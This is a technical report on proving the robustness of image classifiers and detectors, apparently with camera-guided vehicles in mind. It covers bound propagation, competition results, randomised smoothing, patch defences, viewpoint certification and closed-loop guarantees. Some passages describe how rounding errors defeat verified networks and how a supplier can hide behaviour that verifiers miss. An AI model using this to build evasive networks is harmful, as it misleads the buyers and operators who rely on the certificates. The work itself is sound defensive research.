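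With changes of up to 0.2, *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and *x*₂ between 0 and 0.4. *h*₁ can then be as low as 0, and the sum inside *h*₂ can fall to −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0. The lower bound on the score is therefore 0 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the proof fails, even though the true minimum is 0.1 and the network is robust. The two neurons cannot both be zero. With *x*₁ at 0.4, *h*₁ reaches zero only if *x*₂ is 0.4, while *h*₂ reaches zero only if *x*₂ is 0.1 or less. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for their shared dependence on *x*₂, so it combines values that never occur together.

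| Largest change to each input | Lower bound from intervals | True minimum | Is the answer always "truck"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes, and intervals prove it |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Yes, but intervals do not prove it |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | No |

In the last row, lowering *x*₁ to 0.3 and leaving *x*₂ unchanged gives a score of −0.1. The interval bound is −0.2 for changes of both 0.2 and 0.3, although the network is robust only to changes of 0.2. A failed proof therefore does not show that the network is vulnerable.

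Intervals are popular because they take little computation. As *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) notes, the bounds need only two passes through the network, so a fast computer might calculate them during a flight. But the overestimates tend to grow from layer to layer. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the bounds can be quite weak for general networks, and they address this by changing the network instead of the method. They penalise loose interval bounds during training until the network's bounds become tight. The low accuracies of the competition's certified networks suggest that this approach makes networks less accurate.

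### Tighter bounds and case splitting

A tighter method keeps the formulas instead of reducing them to ranges. When the inputs change by up to 0.2, *x*₁ − *x*₂ never falls below zero, so *h*₁ equals *x*₁ − *x*₂ exactly. The value of *h*₂ is harder to describe because its ReLU may or may not cut off a negative number. But max(0, *z*) is never less than *z*, so *h*₂ is at least *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5. Together these give

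score ≥ (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5) − 0.2 = 2*x*₁ − 0.7

The input *x*₂ cancels out. Since *x*₁ is at least 0.4, the score is at least 0.1, which proves robustness. Here, this bound is also the exact minimum. The technique is called linear relaxation because it replaces the bend in the ReLU with a straight line that keeps the bound valid.

The bound depends on the choice of line. The line *h*₂ ≥ 0 is also valid, but it gives a lower bound of −0.2, no better than intervals. Current verifiers therefore adjust the slopes of many such lines to find a good combination, which takes more computing time. In a large network there may be no combination that is good enough.

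Case splitting removes the bend by treating inputs for which *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 is positive separately from the rest. In the positive case, the score is exactly 2*x*₁ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. In the other case, *h*₂ is zero and the score is *x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.2. The ranges alone would again allow a score of −0.2, but in this case *x*₂ is at most 0.5 − *x*₁, so the score is at least 2*x*₁ − 0.7, which is again at least 0.1. The verifier must therefore use each case's condition when it calculates the bound.

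The verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of *x*₂ into five equal strips, it can use plain intervals to prove a positive score in every strip, with 0.02 as the lowest bound. Splitting works well for two inputs but very badly for pictures, because halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

Splitting on neurons can also take a lot of computation. Thirty neurons whose ReLU may go either way can produce more than a billion combinations, and an image network may have thousands of such neurons. Branch and bound avoids most of this work by splitting a case only when a quickly computed bound fails to settle it. The method is complete, meaning that given enough time, and leaving aside rounding errors, it will either prove the property or find a counterexample, an input that violates it. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known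 method is fast in every case, and a complete verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

### What current verifiers can prove

Eleven teams entered VNN-COMP in July 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) recorded eight the year before. The main track had 3,373 cases, each with a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, settling 94 percent of the cases. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

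| Benchmark | Cases | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision warnings from 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small pictures in 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, small pictures in 200 classes | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
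| Road-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These are not estimates of how robust typical networks are, because the people who proposed several of the benchmarks removed cases that were too easy to prove. For the vision transformers, they also removed cases with easily found counterexamples. The collision-warning networks have only 300 neurons each, and because they take only five inputs, a proof can cover a whole range of flight situations, whereas a proof about a picture covers only pictures very similar to it.

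VGG16 has 138 million adjustable values and takes in 150,528 numbers, so the result for it shows how large a network a verifier can handle. But there are only 18 cases, and in some of them only a single pixel may change. By contrast, no program in the competition proved any property of the road-sign classifiers, which use a simplified arithmetic that saves energy but makes analysis harder.

The detector is the most relevant benchmark for camera guidance, but it is heavily simplified. The picture measures 52 by 52 pixels, and a much smaller network replaces the main part of the original detector. The property requires at least one rectangle to report the same object with sufficient confidence. It does not limit additional false rectangles, so a system that satisfies it could still select a decoy. Case splitting seems to matter here, since a deliberately simple entrant that used only linear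 relaxation proved 8 of the 72 properties, while the winner proved 66.

Another benchmark, MetaRoom, deals with camera movements. The winner proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels that far in about a third of a microsecond.

Complete verification is also limited by time. The benchmarks with small pictures allowed 100 seconds per case on a rented server with a graphics processor. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 3,000 pictures in that time. At this speed, complete verification can examine a network before launch but is too slow to check pictures during the terminal phase.

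The competition is weaker evidence about soundness than about speed. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually do not know the right answers. They mainly detect a false proof when another program finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner managed 123. ACT may be better on these networks, but it had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and false proofs are hard to expose on this one because cases with known counterexamples had been removed. Its perfect score deserves suspicion until someone checks it independently.

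Eight of the 13 programs had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. The count includes faulty counterexamples as well as false proofs, so it does not measure unsoundness directly. "Verified" in the results does not always mean that a proof exists. SobolBox's developers describe its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound", and two other entrants can fall back on probabilistic methods for larger networks. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a long-term goal. At present, anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but users must largely trust the verifier when it returns "true".

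### From the ideal network to the deployed one

Most proofs concern an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. Real computers round, so a property proved for the ideal network can be false for the program that runs. The rounded result can depend on how many digits the computer keeps and on the order in which it adds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in the common 32-bit format, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, but as 1 in the 64-bit format, which keeps more digits. In the 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 under the usual rounding rule, but as 1 if the computer subtracts before it adds the 1.

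*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) demonstrated this on networks trained to be robust on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. Jia and Rinard darkened a picture until the verifier only just declared it safe, then searched the permitted set for a version that rounding errors would push into the wrong class. They constructed such pictures for five different ways of running the same network, although the verifier had ruled out any misclassification within the permitted set.

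This attack is a poor model of what an opponent on the ground can do, because the changes in its final step are around two ten-millionths of the brightness range, too small for a camera with 256 levels to register. The result matters more for what counts as a proof. Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier that ignores rounding provides no guarantee against malicious inputs. In practice, a proof with a comfortable margin is much safer than one that barely succeeds, but it is a guarantee only if someone also proves that the rounding errors are smaller than the margin.

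A dishonest supplier can do far more damage. Szász and colleagues added a few neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits so that it detected how the computer was rounding. One version classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, on the same graphics processor, classified 0.11 percent correctly when it received images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it received ten at once. All ten verifier configurations they tried caught the network that reacted to how many images it received at once, but missed the one that reacted to the number format. All ten also missed a harder network that reacted to the order of addition, although its hidden behaviour never appeared in the eight computing environments tested.

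This requires control over the network's design, so an opponent who can only arrange the scene cannot do it. But an untrusted supplier could, so a buyer cannot accept that supplier's network merely because it passed verification.

Compression can unintentionally create a similar gap. Small onboard computers often run a copy of the network whose values have fewer digits, which makes it a different function. Suppose a crude scheme rounds every constant in the toy network to the nearest multiple of 0.3. The multipliers of 1 become 0.9, the 0.5 becomes 0.6 and the 0.2 becomes 0.3. At the original input the score falls from 0.5 to about 0.13, so the answer is still "truck" and an ordinary test would not detect the problem. But if *x*₁ drops from 0.6 to 0.5, the score is −0.03 and the answer is no longer "truck", even though the original network was proved robust to changes of exactly this size.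 Real compression is much finer, but the proof does not carry over unless someone also bounds the difference between the two networks. Verifying the compressed network itself is often simpler.

Image preprocessing can invalidate a robustness proof even if the network is unchanged. If software crops, shrinks or sharpens the camera's picture before it reaches the network, a bound on changes to the network's input is not a bound on changes to the picture. For example, a filter that stretches contrast threefold turns a change of 0.1 in the picture into a change of 0.3 at the network, and the toy network is provably robust to changes of 0.1 but not 0.3. The remedy is to include the filter in *f* and prove the property for changes to the camera's picture.

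Szász and colleagues identify a condition under which bound propagation would be sound in deployment despite rounding, though they offer no finished solution. The computer must always perform the same operations in the same order, and the verifier must follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of digits after the point and rounding errors have a known limit. Either way, the certificate has to specify the hardware, the software and its settings as well as the network.

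## Guarantees for a single image: noise, patches and changes of viewpoint

Bound propagation works best for faint changes to every pixel value in an image. Other methods prove robustness without analysing the network's arithmetic, and some of them cover visible patches. A further group covers small camera movements. Researchers have tested all of these methods on public images, including runway pictures and photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes.

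### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that comes with a guarantee. It makes many copies of an image and adds fresh random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in each copy. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.5 makes the copies extremely grainy. The original classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the original is most likely to give a noisy copy.

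A small change to the picture barely changes the whole collection of possible noisy copies. If the classifier labels nearly all of them "truck", a slight shift cannot turn most of them into buses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated exactly how far this reasoning goes. Let *p*ᴀ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most likely label, and *p*ʙ the probability that it receives the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every picture at a distance of less than *R* from the original, where

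*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴀ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ʙ))

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. If σ is 0.5, *p*ᴀ is 0.99 and *p*ʙ is 0.01, then *R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

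The proof is easiest to follow with only two classes, truck and bus. Of all the classifiers that label 99 percent of the noisy copies "truck", the one most vulnerable to a particular shift separates trucks from buses with a flat boundary at right angles to that shift. One percent of the copies lie beyond the boundary, so it is 2.326 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the original picture. If an opponent shifts the picture by 0.5 towards the boundary, 91 percent of the copies are still labelled "truck". The share falls to 63 percent after a shift of 1.0 and to one half at 1.16, where the answer can change. Every other classifier with the same 99 percent does at least as well, so the proof does not depend on the network's design or size.

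Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the classifier. For any change longer than *R*, some classifier with the same two probabilities would give a different answer. A particular network may still tolerate much larger changes.

The probabilities are unknown, so the computer estimates them. In the experiments it used 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely label and another 100,000 to calculate a cautious lower limit for *p*ᴀ. It assigned all the remaining probability to the runner-up, and abstained if the lower limit was not above one half. The chance of issuing a false certificate for a picture was at most 0.1 percent. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

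The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a system that runs the original network once per picture gets no guarantee. Running the smoothed classifier takes much less computation if no radius is calculated. With 100 noisy copies and a σ of 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture and was right 65 percent of the time, but it abstained on 12 percent of ordinary pictures. With 10,000 copies it abstained on only 1 percent, but needed roughly a hundred times as much computation.

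An opponent may also be able to force the system to abstain without leaving the certified radius. The guarantee ensures that the right label stays ahead, but not that the system will give an answer. Near the edge of the radius, the lead may be so small that a limited sample of noisy copies looks like a tie, and the system then abstains.

### How little a radius covers

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If an opponent spreads a distance of 1.16 evenly over all of them, each changes by only about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. The opponent can instead change one number over its full range, but changing two numbers that much already produces a distance of 1.41. A pixel consists of three numbers, so the certificate does not cover a single pixel that turns from black to white.

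A patch of 32 by 32 pixels fills about 2 percent of this picture and contains 3,072 numbers. It could change each number by only 0.02, or about five brightness levels, and stay within the radius. A patch that changes each number by 0.5 lies at a distance of 27.7, about 24 times the radius. This kind of smoothing therefore provides no useful guarantee against visible patches, though a smoothed classifier may still withstand some of them.

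More noise increases the possible radius but also hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on 500 ImageNet pictures:

| Certified radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Even a radius of 3.0 covers a change of only two pixels from black to white. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, rare errors remain possible, so the largest radius that the computer can certify is about 3.8 times σ. The paper also lists 19 percent certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with a σ of 0.5, which is almost certainly a mistake, because the largest certifiable radius at that σ is about 1.9.

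*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that smoothing with normally distributed noise of equal strength in every pixel value can certify only a ball around the image. Researchers have used other kinds of noise to certify other shapes. But the overview also mentions several negative results about smoothing, so changing the noise distribution is not an easy way around the method's limits.

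### Proving that a patch cannot change the label

Patch defences assume a limit on where the changes are, instead of how large they are. In the usual version, an opponent may put any content into one square of a stated size, anywhere in the picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) proves robustness against such patches by covering parts of the picture with blank masks and comparing the model's answers.

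The patch's location is unknown, so the defence needs enough masks for at least one to cover the patch completely wherever it is. Suppose a picture is one pixel high and six pixels wide, and the patch is two pixels wide. Three masks, each three pixels wide and starting at pixels 1, 3 and 4, are enough. For example, the first mask covers a patch on pixels 2 and 3, and the last covers a patch on pixels 5 and 6. In general, a mask must be at least *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide, where *p* is the width of the patch and *s* is the step from one mask to the next.

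The standard version of PatchCleanser uses six positions in each direction, or 36 masks. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, the formula gives masks 64 pixels wide, each of which hides about 8 percent of the picture. The procedure has two rounds:

1. The classifier labels 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer.
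2. If they disagree, the computer examines each mask whose label differs from the majority. It leaves that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all 36 results agree with the dissenting label, that label is the answer. If no dissenting label passes this test, the majority label is the answer.

To certify a clean picture of a truck, a computer checks that the classifier labels it "truck" under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If it does, no patch of the stated size can make the procedure output "bus". Under a mask that hides the patch, the patched and clean pictures are identical, because they differ only in the patch.

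It follows that the first round cannot agree on "bus", because the copy with *M* yields "truck". A dissenting "bus" cannot pass the second round either, since adding *M* hides the patch and again yields "truck". If "bus" has the majority, then *M* is one of the dissenting masks. It has already removed the patch, so every additional mask yields "truck" and the dissenting label passes. The procedure has no other way to end, so its answer is always "truck".

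The order of two masks makes no difference, so 36 masks form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks. Adding the 36 pairs of a mask with itself brings the check to 666 predictions, which cover all 37,249 possible positions of a patch of this size, with any content.

This check needs a clean picture and its correct label, so Xiang and colleagues do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual pictures in deployment. If the system has only the patched picture and all 666 predictions on it agree, the same theorem shows that the procedure would have given the clean picture the same label. But the opponent can prevent this agreement by changing just one of the 666 predictions, even if the procedure still gives the right answer. The system will therefore often have no certificate for the picture it has just received.

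### What PatchCleanser achieved

PatchCleanser was a large advance in 2021. With the best of three networks, it classified 83.9 percent of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, less than one percentage point below the 84.8 percent that the same network achieved without the defence. Its certified accuracy against a square patch that fills 2 percent of the picture was 62.1 percent. The best earlier method reached 54.6 percent on unaltered pictures and a certified accuracy of 26.0 percent. Many earlier defences used networks in which each internal value depends on only a small part of the picture, which limits a patch's influence but also makes the network less accurate. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so it does not need such networks.

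The guarantee weakens as patches grow. Certified accuracy was 46.1 percent for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5 percent for one of 112 by 112, which fills a quarter of the picture. It also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2 percent against a square that fills 1 percent of the picture, but 49.8 percent when the opponent could choose any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2 percent against a single square of 2 percent, but 45.8 percent against two separate squares of 1 percent each. The defender has to choose masks for the permitted shapes and numbers of patches in advance, and the certificate does not cover any others.

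The main drawback was slowness. The standard version took 672 milliseconds per picture, about the time in which a camera records 20 frames. A faster version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds and still classified 82.7 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, but its certified accuracy fell to 44.3 percent.

A defence can avoid some of this difficulty if it is allowed to abstain. An earlier masking method, Minority Reports, only detects that a patch may be present, and Xiang and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of up to 74.3 percent for it. The figure is higher because raising an alarm is an easier task, but an opponent can make the system abstain every time. When both methods had an ordinary accuracy of about 84 percent, both had a certified accuracy of around 60 percent, so in this comparison abstaining helped little unless the user also accepted more errors on clean pictures.

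Masking also requires the object to remain recognisable when two parts of the picture are missing. If one mask can hide the whole object, the classifier can pass the check only by relying on the background, for example by labelling a picture "truck" because there is a road in it. The certificate would be valid, but it would be weak evidence that the system had recognised the truck.

*PatchCURE* (2023) adapts the method so that the masks can act on values partway through the network, and the computer need not repeat the earlier layers for every mask. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give one picture several labels, and still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for those that give only one.

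### Higher figures from a single round of masks

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5 percent on ImageNet against a patch covering 2 percent of the image, 13.4 points more than PatchCleanser. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 84.5 percent. CertMask uses only one round of masking, in which the masks overlap so that several of them (six in the main experiments) completely hide any given patch. If the predictions for all the masked images agree, the method returns their label. If they disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly six times, if there is one, and otherwise the majority label.

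The published argument for this rule seems incomplete. The four theorems in the conference paper concern how many masks are necessary to cover the patch, and none of them proves that the voting rule returns the right label. Suppose six masks hide the patch and yield "truck". Suppose that one further mask also yields "truck", although part of the patch is still visible, and that all the others yield "bus". "Truck" now appears seven times instead of six, so the method chooses the majority label, "bus". A certificate would have to rule this out for every possible patch, and covering the patch six times does not do so. Until someone closes this gap, the 75.5 percent is safer to treat as a claim than as certified accuracy.

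CertMask's speed advantage over PatchCleanser is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues point out that the work grows in proportion to the number of masks with one round of masking, but can grow with the square of that number with two. However, their formula gives 1,176 masks (42 × 28) for the setting behind the 75.5 percent, while PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions when the first round agrees and 666 to certify an image. The paper reports no measured running times. It also describes PatchCleanser's masks as random, although their positions are fixed, so its explanation of why PatchCleanser does worse calls for some caution.

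### Why detectors are harder to certify

An object detector gives an unknown number of answers per picture instead of one, and a patch can affect any of them, including those for objects elsewhere in the picture. Ordinary errors also cause more trouble, because a detector in effect decides for many regions whether each contains an object. A robust classifier that is wrong about only a small share of regions could therefore still produce a false detection in almost every picture.

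*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) addresses only patches that make a detector miss an object. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a more robust network that maps where objects seem to be, without classifying them. If the map shows an object where the detector has drawn no rectangle, the system raises an alert. If the detector draws a rectangle where the map is empty, the system keeps the detector's result. The robust network misses many objects, but this rule keeps those misses from doing harm in ordinary use.

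The proof concerns the map. Each feature the robust network extracts depends on an area of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only some of the features. The network also discards negative evidence, so the most a patch can do to hide an object is erase the positive evidence in the features it touches. For each possible position of the patch, a computer deletes that evidence and checks whether enough remains to show the object. If enough remains for every position, the object is certified, which means that the system will either detect at least part of it or raise an alert, whatever the patch contains.

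The table shows the share of objects that received a certificate when the ordinary detector was YOLOv4. The patch measured 32 by 32 pixels and filled about 0.6 percent of the picture. The detector found 80 percent of the objects in unaltered pictures, except in MS COCO, where it found 60 percent.

| Image collection | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object | False alerts on clean pictures |
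|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, everyday objects | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| MS COCO, everyday objects | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| KITTI, road scenes | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

When the patch was on the object itself, more than 90 percent of objects had no guarantee. This is partly because many objects are tiny, and 44 percent of those in MS COCO are smaller than the patch. The test is also strict, since an object gets no certificate if the attack could succeed at even one patch position. A lower threshold for the map would certify more objects but raise more false alerts. These figures are from 2021 and depend on the robust classifiers of that time, so a system built today could probably do better.

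The guarantee covers only attempts to hide an object with one patch in one picture, not patches that create false objects. The map contains no classes, so a patch that makes the detector label a truck as a bus raises no alert. The guarantee also counts an alert as a success. This is reasonable in a car whose driver can take over, but an opponent who only wants to interrupt the system might do so by provoking alerts.

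### Changes of viewpoint

When a camera moves, almost every number in its picture may change, and many change a lot. At the edge of a white sign on a dark background, a shift of one pixel can turn a number from 0 to 1. A ball or box around the original picture that was large enough to include the new view would also include vast numbers of pictures that no camera could produce from that scene. A network will usually fail on some of these, so no proof for the whole set is possible even if it handles every real view correctly.

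A better perturbation set contains only the pictures that a camera could take from a stated range of positions and angles. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Hanjiang Hu and colleagues that uses smoothing to certify networks against such changes in camera position and angle. That approach needs a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the scene, to work out what the camera would record from elsewhere. This requirement is hard to meet outside a prepared environment, especially if someone may have rearranged the scene since it was mapped.

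Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, avoid the map by assuming that the scene is flat. If a camera views a flat surface from two positions, a fixed formula links the two pictures. The point (*u*, *v*) in one picture moves to (*u*′, *v*′) in the other, where

*u*′ = (*h*₁₁*u* + *h*₁₂*v* + *h*₁₃) / (*h*₃₁*u* + *h*₃₂*v* + *h*₃₃)

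*v*′ = (*h*₂₁*u* + *h*₂₂*v* + *h*₂₃) / (*h*₃₁*u* + *h*₃₂*v* + *h*₃₃)

This is a homography. The nine values *h* depend on the camera, its movement and the position of the surface. Dividing by the lower expression accounts for perspective, which makes nearer parts of the surface look larger. If the camera only turns on the spot, the formula holds even for scenes that are not flat. For a camera with a focal length equivalent to 500 pixels, a sideways turn of 1 degree shifts the middle of the picture by 500 × tan 1°, or about 9 pixels. A turn of 5 degrees shifts it by about 44.

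With the formula, the method can follow the brightness of each pixel as the camera turns or moves. The resulting curve can be very irregular, so the method encloses it between straight lines that a verifier can process. It fits these lines to sample points, but the curve might still cross a line between two samples. To rule this out, the method calculates a limit on how fast the brightness can change. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.4 at both 0 and 1 degree, and its brightness cannot change by more than 0.2 per degree. Halfway between the samples it can differ from 0.4 by at most 0.1, so it stays between 0.3 and 0.5 throughout. The method uses the limit to move each line outwards far enough that the curve cannot cross it, which makes the bounds sound. A complete verifier then checks whether the network's answer can change anywhere within these bounds.

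The results were poor for most movements. Durand and colleagues tested 100 pictures each of handwritten digits, small everyday objects from CIFAR-10 and German road signs, varying one movement at a time. For sideways turns of up to 5 degrees, they certified 25 percent of the digits, 7 percent of the everyday objects and none of the road signs. The shares were higher for rotation around the line of sight, at 61 percent of the digits and 69 percent of the everyday objects, possibly because training often includes rotated pictures. For digits, the certified share fell from 76 percent for turns of up to 1 degree to zero for turns of up to 10 degrees.

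Because 178 checks ran out of time, the result for road signs does not show that every sign was vulnerable. A turning camera also brings into view parts of the scene that the original picture does not contain. The experiments filled these areas with black. Filling them with a mirrored copy of the nearby picture instead raised the certified share for everyday objects from 34 to 42 percent for turns of up to 2.5 degrees, but made no difference for road signs.

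The researchers also tested a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They certified 16 percent of the test pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. The network was not trained for robustness, so these figures reflect an ordinary network rather than the best achievable. The movements tested are still far larger than those in the verification competition's MetaRoom benchmark. But a camera travelling at 30 metres per second and recording 30 frames per second moves a metre between frames, ten times the distance in the runway test.

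The method ignores parallax, the way near objects shift against distant ones and hide different parts of them. A runway is a favourable case because it is nearly flat. A truck has sides that come into view as the camera changes position, so a proof based on a flat picture of it does not cover what the camera would record during such movements.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table compares the main methods by the changes they cover, the share of cases they certify and the computing time they need. Each percentage refers to a different perturbation set and task, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the methods.

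| Method | Changes covered | Certified share | Computing cost | Outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Any changes with a total distance below 1.0 | 37% of ImageNet pictures | 110 seconds to certify a picture | Visible patches, camera movement |
| PatchCleanser | Any content in one square that fills 2% of the picture | 62.1% of ImageNet pictures | 666 predictions to certify a picture, 0.67 seconds to classify one | Larger patches, faint changes elsewhere, camera movement |
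| DetectorGuard | One small patch on an object, meant to hide it | 1.9 to 7.5% of objects | About 0.06 seconds per picture with two graphics processors | Wrong classes, false objects, camera movement |
| Homography verification | Camera movement of 10 centimetres past a flat scene | 16% of runway pictures | On a laptop, on average from about 50 seconds for digits to over an hour and a half for road signs | Patches, noise, solid objects seen from a new position |

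Certification usually has drawbacks, but lower accuracy on clean pictures is not always one of them. Smoothing does reduce this accuracy, because the classifier has to work on very noisy pictures, and networks trained for bound propagation lose accuracy too. PatchCleanser keeps nearly all of it but needs more computing time, while DetectorGuard keeps nearly all of it but certifies few objects. Besides certified accuracy, a buyer would therefore need to know a method's accuracy on clean pictures, its rate of abstentions or false alerts, and whether the computer can run the certified procedure at the camera's frame rate.

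A buyer cannot combine separate certificates for patches and camera movements into a guarantee against both at once. Suppose a network's score for "truck" is 0.5 and the answer changes when the score falls below zero. One proof shows that no permitted patch can lower the score by more than 0.3, and another shows the same for any permitted camera movement. Neither can change the answer alone, but together they might lower the score by 0.6 or even more, since the patch may work better from the new angle. A guarantee against both requires a proof that covers patches and camera movements in combination.

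## From one image to a whole flight

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 300 images in ten seconds. Certifying every one of them would still not establish where the vehicle ends up, because each output changes the steering, which changes the vehicle's position and therefore the next image. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that robustness on individual images does not address what happens over many steps. A guarantee for a closed loop like this has to cover the vehicle's movements, for instance that an aircraft never leaves the runway.

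Researchers have mostly studied such guarantees on civil systems. Their standard example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading is off. A simple controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

### Why guarantees for single images do not add up

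Suppose that the answer to each of 300 images is right with probability 0.99. If errors in different images are independent, the probability that all 300 answers are right is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

As in RAND's calculation for video frames, independence is a poor assumption. If we don't know how the errors are related, the probability of an error-free run could be anything from 0, if the errors are spread out so that every run contains at least one, to 0.99, if they all fall in the same 1 percent of runs. A guarantee of 0.99 for the whole run, regardless of dependence, would require an error probability of at most 0.01/300, or one in 30,000, for each image.

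This calculation works well for some probabilities. In the experiments with randomised smoothing, the chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1 percent per image, and it came from fresh random sampling, which an opponent does not control. Over 300 images these chances add up to at most 30 percent, so the probability that all the certificates are valid is at least 70 percent, and more sampling would raise that figure. The calculation does not work well for certified accuracy, because even if 99 percent of test images have certificates, a single cause such as a low sun or a printed sign can leave hundreds of consecutive images without one.

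Requiring an error-free run is also stricter than requiring a safe one. If the vehicle can tolerate ten wrong answers and errors are independent, more than 99.9 percent of runs stay within that limit. If we don't know how the errors depend on each other, the average is still three per run, so at most 3/11 of runs, or 27 percent, can contain more than ten. But these figures assume that 0.99 holds for every image in the run. A few errors may take the vehicle to a position that the test images hardly cover, and an object that causes an error in one image is usually still there in the next.

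The effect of an error also depends on the controller. Imagine a vehicle that estimates its distance from a centre line in every picture, with a certificate that no estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre. If *x* is the true distance, *e* the error and *k* the share of the estimated distance that the controller corrects before the next picture, then

new *x* = *x* − *k*(*x* + *e*)

The table shows how far from the line the vehicle ends up after many pictures.

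| Controller | Error always 1 metre to the same side | Error of 1 metre that switches sides each time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects half the estimated distance (*k* = 0.5) | 1 metre | 0.33 metres |
| Corrects one and a half times the distance (*k* = 1.5) | 1 metre | 3 metres |

The certificate for each image is the same in all four cases. With the cautious controller, errors that switch sides largely cancel out and a persistent error does the most harm, but with the controller that overcorrects, the switching errors are worse. A proof for the whole run therefore has to include the controller and cover every possible sequence of errors.

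### Passing a limit on perception error to a reachability analysis

A reachability analysis computes every state a system could enter. In the example with *k* = 0.5, a vehicle within *r* metres of the line will be within 0.5*r* + 0.5 metres of it after the next picture. If it starts within 4 metres, the limits are 2.5, 1.75 and 1.375 metres after one, two and three pictures, and they approach 1 metre. The calculation covers every sequence of errors of up to 1 metre, including one chosen by an opponent. It does not assume that the errors are independent, and it needs no images once the limit on the error is established.

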